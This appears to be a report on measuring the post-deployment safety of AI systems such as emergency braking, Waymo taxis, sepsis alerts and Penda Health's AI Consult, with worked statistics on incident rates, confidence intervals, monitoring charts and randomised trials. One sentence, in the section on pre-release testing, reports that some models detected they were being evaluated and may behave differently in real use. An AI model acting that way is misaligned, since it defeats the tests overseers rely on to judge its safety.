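# Measuring the real-world effects of AI systems that perform safety-critical tasks after deployment

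## What it means to measure safety after deployment

Measuring the safety of an AI system after deployment means finding out what happens to people once the system is in ordinary use, and above all whether fewer of them are harmed than would have been without it. This applies to any AI system that performs a safety-critical task, one where a mistake or omission can injure or kill someone, such as braking a car, driving a taxi, noticing that a hospital patient is getting worse, or checking a clinician's work. Depending on the task, the system acts alone or warns a person, who then decides what to do.

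### Four systems

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar example. According to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*, sensors detect when a car is about to hit a vehicle or pedestrian in front, and the system brakes if the driver has not. Drivers used to do all the braking themselves, and they still do nearly all of it. The system can fail to brake, and the crash happens anyway, or it can brake when there is no danger, and the car behind may run into it. The system is already standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

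*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the level of automation used in driverless taxis as one where the vehicle is entirely responsible for the driving and needs no human driver, as long as it stays within a specified set of conditions. A failure can hurt passengers, other motorists or pedestrians. In 2018 an Uber development vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. Later, a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian after a collision with another car threw the person into its path.

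In hospitals, software estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Nurses and doctors still check for sepsis by examining patients and reading charts, as they did before the software. A missed case can mean late treatment, organ failure and death. False alarms do harm more slowly. Patients get antibiotics they don't need, and staff who have seen too many alerts stop reading them.

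The fourth system is a language model that checks a clinician's notes. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, which works in the background of the medical record. Each time the clinician moves on from an important field, such as diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour and a reason for it. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Clinical officers previously had to catch their own mistakes, with some help from software that gave reminders for common conditions. A missed mistake can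 send a sick child home, and a bad suggestion from the tool can lead a clinician to abandon a correct decision.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers test such systems before releasing them, and the tests find faults. For instance, NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 cars showed that current braking systems have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. But track tests cannot show how often drivers get into those situations, or whether they pay less attention once they trust the brakes.

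Examining a model on its own cannot show whether clinicians will use it or act on its advice. For the first version of AI Consult, in 2024, Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, gave 85 of the model's answers four or five points out of five, and judged none unsafe. But clinicians had to click a button to get the advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. Reviewers also found many cases in which the advice was correct but the clinician had not acted on it.

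*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into "at least partial working operation", and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. It covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider social and economic trends. The report gives several reasons why pre-deployment tests fall short. Testers mostly work in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. Many AI systems can respond differently to the same input. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

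Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own question:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operations: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs of high quality?
- security: is it secure against attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to the relevant rules?
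- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

None of the six categories is defined by injuries or deaths. A braking system could pass the functionality check every day, braking exactly when its designers intended, and still make no difference to the number of people killed. The last category comes closest, but Rao and colleagues list its lack of metrics for benefits to people as a gap. They find that everyone involved agrees that monitoring is needed, but that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still "nascent". One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

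Monitoring after deployment is also limited in practice, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Deployed systems produce plenty of data as they run, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) mainly examines whether such data can support a judgement about the system.

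### Harmful events, exposure and a comparison

Any claim that a system is safe, or safer than an alternative, needs a count of harmful events, a measure of exposure, and a baseline for comparison. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or patients seen. Dividing the number of harmful events by the exposure gives the incident rate.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
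|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in a year | 12 | 40 |
| Miles driven | 2 million | 20 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 6 | 2 |
| Human drivers on the same streets, crashes per million miles | 9 | 1.5 |

Fleet A looks much safer by crash count, with 12 crashes to Fleet B's 40, but its crash rate per mile is three times as high. The last row compares each fleet with human drivers covering the same distance in the same area, and on that measure Fleet A looks safer again. It works in a crowded city centre, where human drivers would have had 18 crashes, six more than it had. Fleet B works in quiet suburbs, where human drivers would have had 30, ten fewer than it had.

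Missing data makes it hard to measure the safety of automated vehicles in practice. NHTSA collects crash reports from companies that operate these vehicles, but does not require them to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA warns that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric", in part because several companies may report the same crash. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company published the mileage they needed.

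A rate can also mislead when the system changes what is counted as exposure, the rate's denominator. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients a year, of whom 20 die. It then installs an alert that leads staff to look harder for sepsis. The next year they diagnose 160 cases among the same number of admissions, and 20 patients die again. The extra 60 are mild cases that would previously have gone unrecorded. The death rate among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to 12.5%, although the alert has not saved anyone. Deaths per admission would have been a better measure because it did not change.

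The comparison is the hardest part because it stands in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the AI system. Nobody can observe that. NHTSA expects its new braking standard to save at least 360 lives a year, but even if it does, no one will be able to identify the people it saved. People do make counterfactual claims about single cases, sometimes convincingly. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), Njeri, a Penda clinician, credits AI Consult with a child's diagnosis that a specialist later confirmed: "That's something I would have missed on any other day." She may well be right, but no one can observe the same visit without the tool, and one case doesn't show how often the tool helps in this way or how often it makes things worse.

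To measure a system's effect, researchers look for a comparison group of similar people, vehicles or periods without the system. If nobody set one up in advance, they may use a human benchmark, which is a rate calculated from records of people doing the same task. The result depends on which comparison they choose. For example, Teoh and colleagues point out that human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a vehicle that crashes less often than average may still be less safe than a careful driver.

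When a system prevents harm, it also removes some of the evidence that it works. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record may look just like that of a false alarm. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports the same problem among teams running machine-learning systems in other settings. Some of these teams deliberately withhold the system's action from a small group to see what happens without it. Others cannot, because doing so would break compliance rules or cost the business too much. In a hospital, the small group would be patients, which makes withholding the action harder to justify ethically, though not always impossible.

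### From output to outcome

A person usually has to act before a system's output can affect anyone's health. The model returns a red alert, the clinician reads it and may change the prescription, the patient may take the medicine, and some days later the patient may or may not be better. This chain is longest for the sepsis alert, which may need a nurse, a doctor and a laboratory before treatment starts. It is very short for a driverless taxi, because the vehicle carries out its own decisions.

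In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda that measured the quality of the tool's advice, how clinicians responded to it, and how patients fared. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%. Clinicians with the tool still wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The share of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days did not differ significantly between the two groups.

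Looking only at the alerts would have given a success rate of 92%. The quality of the notes is a process measure, which shows how well people or systems did the task. Treatment failure is an outcome measure, which shows what happened to the patients. Process measures are attractive because every visit yields one, whereas serious outcomes are rare in primary care. The trial recorded 33 hospitalisations and deaths among 9,691 patients. Relying on process measures means assuming that better process leads to better health, which is often reasonable but needs to be checked.

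Process measures can also be ambiguous. In Penda's earlier study, Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. They took this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. But alerts could equally have fallen because the model had become worse at detecting errors. The first explanation became credible only with other evidence, from doctors who rated the visits independently.

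Health researchers still leave measuring outcomes for later. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends monitoring after release but suggests tracking health outcomes only "ideally, and in the long term", and warns that organisations hold their data separately. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), AI evaluation in general is also biased towards models and their outputs, and leaves out who uses a system, under what conditions and with what oversight.

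### Bounded functions and open-ended systems

A safety result holds only for the operating domain in which researchers obtained it. The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and cases in which a system is meant to work. Between 2021 and 2024 Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human record. Those crashes made up 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how the cars would do on a freeway.

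Engineers and regulators can write down the domain of a bounded function. For example, the US braking standard, as summarised in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph. The car must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The system has essentially one action, braking, and the harms it might prevent or cause are collisions.

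An open-ended system is one whose inputs, uses and possible actions nobody can list in advance. Penda's reminder system of 2019 and 2020 was narrower. It used decision trees for some common conditions, so its intended effects could be stated beforehand. Within a year, with other improvement work going on alongside, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. Penda's AI Consult is more open-ended because it reads free text about any complaint in a patient of any age and writes new advice each time. It is still far from fully open-ended, since it can only advise, and only through a coloured alert. Even so, Agweyu and colleagues leave open which outcome a trial of such a general tool should measure. Choosing an outcome becomes harder as systems gain more uses and more ways to act.

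This report orders kinds of evidence by how well they supply the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system. After explaining how much use is needed to estimate a rate, it starts with randomised trials, because chance decides who gets the system. Next are comparisons of cars with and without a feature, and of hospitals before and after an alert was introduced. These have a real comparison group, but other differences between the groups may also affect the outcome, which is called confounding. Driverless taxis are mostly compared with a human benchmark. Incident reports usually include no comparison, and the investigator of a single crash has to reason out what would have happened otherwise. Open-ended systems follow because they are hard to assess with any of these methods.

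## Statistical theory: how much use is needed before a rate means anything

The hypothetical Fleet A from the last section had 12 injury crashes in 2 million miles, where human drivers would have had 18. If the same cars drove the same streets for another 2 million miles, they might have 8 crashes or 17, even if nothing about them had changed. Before concluding that Fleet A is safer than human drivers, an analyst has to know how much of the gap between 12 and 18 chance alone could produce.

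### From a count to an interval

The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. If the true rate is λ per mile and a fleet drives n miles, the expected count is μ = λn, and the probability of seeing exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

In this model, the standard deviation of the count, which measures how far the count typically is from its expected value μ, equals the square root of μ. A fleet expected to have 100 crashes will usually be within about 10 of that number, an error of 10%. A fleet expected to have 4 will often be off by 2, an error of 50%. Precision therefore depends on the number of events, and extra miles improve it only by producing more events.

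A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For counts above about 30, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root is close enough. Smaller counts need an exact method, which excludes a value of μ only if it would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For Fleet A's 12 crashes, the exact interval is 6.2 to 21 crashes, or 3.1 to 10.5 per million miles, which includes the human rate of 9 on the same streets. Fleet B's 40 crashes give an interval of 1.4 to 2.7 per million miles, which just includes the human rate of 1.5 on its streets. So neither fleet's crash rate is yet statistically distinguishable from that of human drivers.

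To compare two rates, analysts usually take their ratio. The standard error of its logarithm, s, is about √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the two counts, and the 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96s) to the ratio multiplied by it. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, and 900,509 police-reported crashes among human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate. Here e^(1.96s) is about 1.28, so the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40. Only three of Waymo's crashes involved cyclists. For those crashes the ratio is 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's rate could be anywhere from well under half the human rate to more than three times as high.

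The size of the human record hardly matters here, because 1/900,509 is close to zero. Waymo illustrates this on its safety data page with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human comparison group has more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely changes the interval.

These intervals account only for chance. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, Teoh and colleagues had marked 39 as only "maybe" reportable, and without those the ratio would be 0.12, far outside the interval. The Poisson assumptions can also fail. If one software fault affects many cars in the same week, crashes cluster, the count varies more than the model allows, and the calculated interval is too narrow.

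### Zero events and the rule of three

When nothing has happened yet, the simple formula gives an interval from zero to zero, which is absurd. The Poisson formula does better. With k = 0 it reduces to e^(−λn), the probability of a clean record over n miles. The upper bound on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so

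λ ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a rate is about 3/n after zero events in n units of exposure. This bound is one-sided; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail, is about 3.7/n. The units can be patients as well as miles. If a tool has caused no deaths among a clinic's first 300 patients, the clinic can rule out only death rates above about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence.

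Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal involvements (vehicles in crashes where someone died) in about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal involvements in 50 million miles, with a one in three chance, e^(−1.1), of having none. By the rule of three, Waymo's record is compatible with any rate up to 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. To rule out the human rate, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles (3/0.022) without a fatal crash.

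### The 275 million miles of 2016

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. Starting from the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's whole fleet at the time was 55 test cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles. The 275 million figure is twice the 136 million above mainly because Kalra and Paddock's rate counts deaths while the later rate counts vehicles, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once in theirs and twice in the later one. The later rate also covers city streets but not freeways.

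A clean record is the best case. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a fleet would first have to kill people: (1.96/0.2)² = 96 of them, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is better than people takes longer still when the improvement is modest. If H is the human rate and L the fleet's true rate, the required mileage is

n = L × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − L))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock got 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. For 5% fewer they got 215 billion. The gap H − L enters squared, so large improvements are much easier to see. By the same formula, a fleet that halved the death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles.

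They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. That was right about test-driving, but the cars have since covered the miles by carrying passengers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million.

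The record now includes fatal crashes, though. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal claims, describes a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding Tesla hit a stationary, empty Waymo. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) describes a crash that September in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of another empty Waymo and was then run over by a second vehicle. By these accounts, other drivers started both crashes, but both count toward Waymo's rate because the human rate also includes vehicles that someone else hit.

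Waymo does not count fatal crashes separately because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its other figures limit the possible number, since they imply about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. These figures omit cases for which Waymo has not obtained a police report.

At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If the two known fatal crashes are the only ones, the chance of two or fewer at that rate is 6%, slightly above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. With a third crash, the chance of three or fewer would be 15%. The calculation is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities, but it supports Waymo's reluctance to make a claim about deaths. The record suggests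 fewer deaths than human drivers would cause, but does not establish it.

### Ways round scarcity

The most common remedy is to count less severe events. The human rates and the 50 million Waymo miles in the table come from Teoh and colleagues.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 50 million miles at that rate | Waymo | Miles without one that would rule out the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
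| Police-reportable crash | 4.06 | 203 | 64 | 0.7 million |
| Crash with a nonfatal injury | 1.49 | 74 | 14 | 2 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 1.1 | 0 | 136 million |

Engineers proposed this remedy within days of the RAND report. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes mattered more than deaths, because seat belts and airbags would keep preventing crashes from becoming fatal whoever was driving. From the RAND graph, he estimated that a million miles would be enough, which a hundred cars could drive in a year. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that the cars would have to face the same conditions as human drivers, equally often. Bishop's estimate also assumed no crashes, but Google's cars had already had 11 in 1.3 million miles, most of them too minor for an official report.

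If we count less serious events to estimate the effect on deaths, we assume that deaths will fall in proportion. They may not, because fatal crashes differ from minor ones. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. A single overall reduction obscures that difference, and we cannot apply it to deaths without knowing which kinds of crash cause them. Very minor events are also hard to compare, because nobody records them for human drivers. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and it has no reliable human figure for comparison.

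Near misses, which are events that could have hurt someone but didn't, are even more common. Examples include a car braking hard for a cyclist and a pharmacist catching a tenfold overdose. When developers tested self-driving cars with a human behind the wheel, the human took over if a crash seemed imminent. The developers then analysed what the car would have done otherwise, as Kalra and Paddock describe. Takeovers provide evidence without an injury, but only while cars have a human driver. The results also depend on how developers reconstruct the event, and nervous test drivers take over more often than calm ones.

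Near misses are hard to use because the ratio of near misses to real harm can differ between human drivers and software. Suppose that for human drivers one hard stop in 10,000 ends in a serious crash. Software that brakes early and often could double the number of hard stops while halving the number of crashes, and anyone applying the human ratio would conclude that it was twice as dangerous.

Simulation avoids the wait for enough real-world use. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the sample includes only crashes that people had, so it leaves out any mistake that software makes and people don't.

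Pooling cities also raises the count, and only the pooled figures are precise. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a Waymo crash rate 3% higher than the human one, but that rests on two crashes, so the interval runs from about a quarter of the human rate to four times it. The pooled human rate has to weight each city by its share of the fleet's miles. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so without this weighting a fleet could appear to improve merely by shifting its cars to Phoenix.

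Insurers have long used a compromise between pooling everything and pooling nothing. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied it to driverless taxis. A city's estimate is a weighted average of its own record and the average of all cities, and in the simplest version the weight on its own record is

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

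where N is the number of crashes in the city and τ² measures how much cities truly differ. If τ² is 0.05, a city with 20 crashes gets a weight of one half and a city with 5 gets one fifth. With 648 Waymo crashes in four cities and 116 million miles, Jang's fuller model gave weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so even the best-documented city drew more than half of its estimate from elsewhere.

For a city with no record, such as Miami or Boston, the model's estimate relies most on data from similar cities. The model learns similarity from road layouts and human drivers' crash rates. It is still unknown whether cities that are similar for human drivers are also similar for driving software, and Jang calculates that the benefit of the learned similarity would become detectable only with about twelve cities.

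*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another message on the same mailing list, raises a more basic objection to starting from zero. It argues that nobody builds such a car without abundant precautions, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose they think it 90% likely that a car has a tenth of the human fatal-crash rate and 10% likely that it has the same rate. Fifty million miles without a death would raise the 90% to 96%. If they had started at 50%, the same miles would raise it to only 73%. The message acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence and that strong claims remain hard to prove. An outsider who doesn't share the developer's starting confidence has little reason to accept the conclusion.

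### Watching a rate over time

Monitoring involves testing the data repeatedly, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. A hospital that tests each month's data at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46. If it tests all the data accumulated so far instead, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly because each test reuses earlier data, but it still reaches about 14% after five evenly spaced tests. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

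Repeated testing can also exaggerate good results. With two fatal crashes so far, Waymo would pass the 5% test against the human rate at about 286 million miles if it had no third fatal crash before then. A company that recalculated every quarter and announced the first quarter in which it passed would overstate its evidence. Waymo describes guarding against this by publishing its human benchmarks in advance and making a comparison only once a prior power analysis indicates that there is enough mileage.

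A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small signs of trouble while keeping false alarms rare. A hospital might expect one serious medication error a month and want to notice if the rate doubles. It could raise an alarm in any month with four or more errors. At the normal rate, this would give a false alarm about once in 53 months, and after a doubling the alarm would take seven months on average. With a CUSUM, the hospital instead keeps a running score. Each month it adds the number of errors and subtracts 1.5, halfway between the normal and doubled rates. The score never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 4.

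| Month | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 (alarm) |

No single month had four errors, so the simple rule would have missed this run. At the normal error rate, the chart gives a false alarm about once in ten years, and it takes about seven and a half months on average to detect a doubling of the rate. Compared with the simple rule, it gives less than half as many false alarms but detects a doubling two weeks later. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer and detection slower.

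A sequential test lets an analyst reach a verdict as soon as the evidence allows. The analyst fixes two hypotheses beforehand, such as that a fleet has the human rate of fatal crashes or a tenth of it, and after every mile calculates how many times more probable the record is under the second. If the fleet has the human rate, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks. Without a fatal crash, the ratio reaches 20 after 151 million miles, so being able to check at any time requires 15 million more miles than the single test at 136 million. Each fatal crash divides the ratio by ten and adds 116 million miles to the distance required. Waymo's 271.3 million miles with two fatal crashes would give a ratio of about 2.

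### When the software changes

All these calculations assume a single rate for the whole fleet, although its developers keep changing the software. The federal report on the Tempe crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), lists the software as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". A report on a minor collision the next July, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists Version 11. Jang points out that each software release abruptly changes what the insurer is insuring, whereas the population of human drivers changes only gradually.

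Waymo combines its miles across versions. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long grouped braking systems from different manufacturers to measure the technology's effect. Combining the miles is a reasonable way to estimate how the service has affected road safety so far. It provides weaker evidence about whether the current version is safe, which Waymo treats as a separate question for the tests it runs before each release.

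At the opposite extreme, the count could start again with every release. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If each version lasted one quarter, none would come close to the 136 million miles needed to draw any conclusion about deaths. At its overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would have about 34 injury crashes in a quarter, compared with about 190 for human drivers over the same distance. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.13 to 0.25, so one quarter's driving would be enough to detect a release that doubled the injury rate, but probably not one with a rare and deadly fault.

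Discounting old miles is a compromise between the two. If an old mile counts for half, a fleet needs twice as many of them to support the same claim. Jang does something similar by giving each version its own adjustment and assuming that versions resemble one another until the data show otherwise. The discount is hard to choose. An update might correct a map or rewrite the planner, and crash counts are usually too small to show which change calls for the larger discount, so the choice has to rest on an engineering argument about what changed.

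### Tests for clinical prediction models

A hospital model can become less reliable even when its software stays the same, because patients or medical practice change. Dolin and colleagues propose detecting this with formal hypothesis tests instead of occasional manual checks. Their proposal covers predictive models, such as sepsis scores, but not models that generate text.

The first stage tests whether the data have changed since the model was approved. The patients may differ, perhaps because the hospital now serves an older district. The disease may have become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the link between measurements and disease may have shifted, perhaps because of a new treatment guideline or because staff are acting on the model's own alerts. If the test finds a change, the hospital checks in the second stage whether the change matters. It sets a tolerance,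 τ, which is the largest drop in performance it will accept, and tests whether the drop since approval exceeds τ. It can also test whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum. Finally, the hospital looks for the groups of patients worst affected, since a stable average can hide a serious decline in a few groups.

The second stage requires labels giving each patient's true diagnosis, which are slow and expensive to get. Dolin and colleagues suggest using substitutes, such as billing codes or 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission, and choosing the most informative cases to label. They acknowledge that substitutes are noisy and can themselves drift. Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated looks do: 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the error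 across many simultaneous tests and remain valid whenever someone checks the results. They also mention that other researchers have used CUSUM charts to track changes in the inputs to medical AI.

They prefer this to letting the model keep learning from new patients. Such a model adapts quickly, but it needs a steady supply of labels, can lose accuracy without anyone noticing, and leaves regulators with no fixed version to examine.

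The test assumes that performance is still acceptable and raises an alarm only on strong evidence to the contrary. This choice is open to question because a hospital that collects little data will rarely get an alarm. Suppose a model was right for 85% of patients at approval and the tolerance is five points. Staff label 200 new cases and find it right in 76%. The nine-point drop is over the tolerance, but with only 200 cases the excess could be chance, so the model passes. It would fail if staff had labeled 800 cases and found the same 76%.

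Statisticians can reverse the burden of proof with a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock also mention for driverless cars. The hospital would then presume that the drop is too large and keep the model only if the data ruled that out. To stay in use, the model would have to be right in at least 84% of 200 cases or at least 82% of 800.

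## Randomised trials in live service

A confidence interval allows for chance but not for confounding. Suppose Penda Health had offered AI Consult, its note-checking tool, to any clinician who wanted it. The most careful clinicians might have signed up first, and their patients might have done better even without the tool. Adding more patients would have narrowed the interval without removing this bias.

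A randomised trial assigns the tool at random, so nothing about the clinicians or their patients can influence who gets it. At the outset, the two groups therefore differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Outcomes in the group without the tool can then be used to estimate the counterfactual, and the confidence interval accounts for the chance differences between the groups.

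### Why trials randomise clinicians or sites

Most drug trials randomise patients one at a time, which gives the most information per patient. This works because giving one patient a pill doesn't change how the doctor treats the next, but a tool that corrects clinicians may well affect how they treat later patients. If AI Consult reminds a clinician on Monday to record a child's temperature, she will probably remember on Tuesday, when she sees a child in the comparison group. Researchers avoid this through cluster randomisation, which assigns groups of patients together, such as all the patients of one clinician. If a whole team sees the tool's output, as with a sepsis alert on a ward, they have to randomise wards or hospitals.

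Clusters cost precision. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so the hundredth patient adds less information than the first. The design effect measures the loss:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per cluster, and ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a cluster, from 0 (no more alike than between clusters) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of patients by the design effect, D, gives the number of individually randomised patients who would provide the same information. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 for their 2026 trial at Penda, with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Under that assumption, their 9,691 patients provided as much information as about 6,500 individually randomised patients. Randomising the 16 clinics instead, with about 600 patients each, would have given a design effect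 of 4.4 at the same ρ and reduced that number to 2,200.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda first tested the current version of AI Consult between January and April 2025. It gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to those who did not, 39,849 in total. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the study involved an AI tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

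After a month of settling in, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the reviewers found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool and treatment errors in more than half. Yet most patients recovered. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

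The reviewers judged the clinicians' notes without meeting the patients, and the tool also changed how clinicians wrote notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician asks about a cough but doesn't write down the answer, a reviewer can't tell that the clinician asked. Some of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping, and longer notes could make a difference appear where there is none. Reviewers also disagreed a good deal about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of reviewers scored between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

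GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed 22% fewer treatment errors, a larger effect than the physicians' ratings showed. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had already helped shape the notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so the obvious next step was an independent trial that measured patients' health.

Asking patients whether they were satisfied would not have reliably shown whether their treatment was appropriate. Patients who received medicines that a reviewer judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients apparently wanted an antibiotic and were content with one they did not need.

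### The trial of treatment failure

Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled patients from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and Kenyan family physicians then decided which cases were treatment failures. Neither group knew which patients had been seen with the tool. A treatment failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

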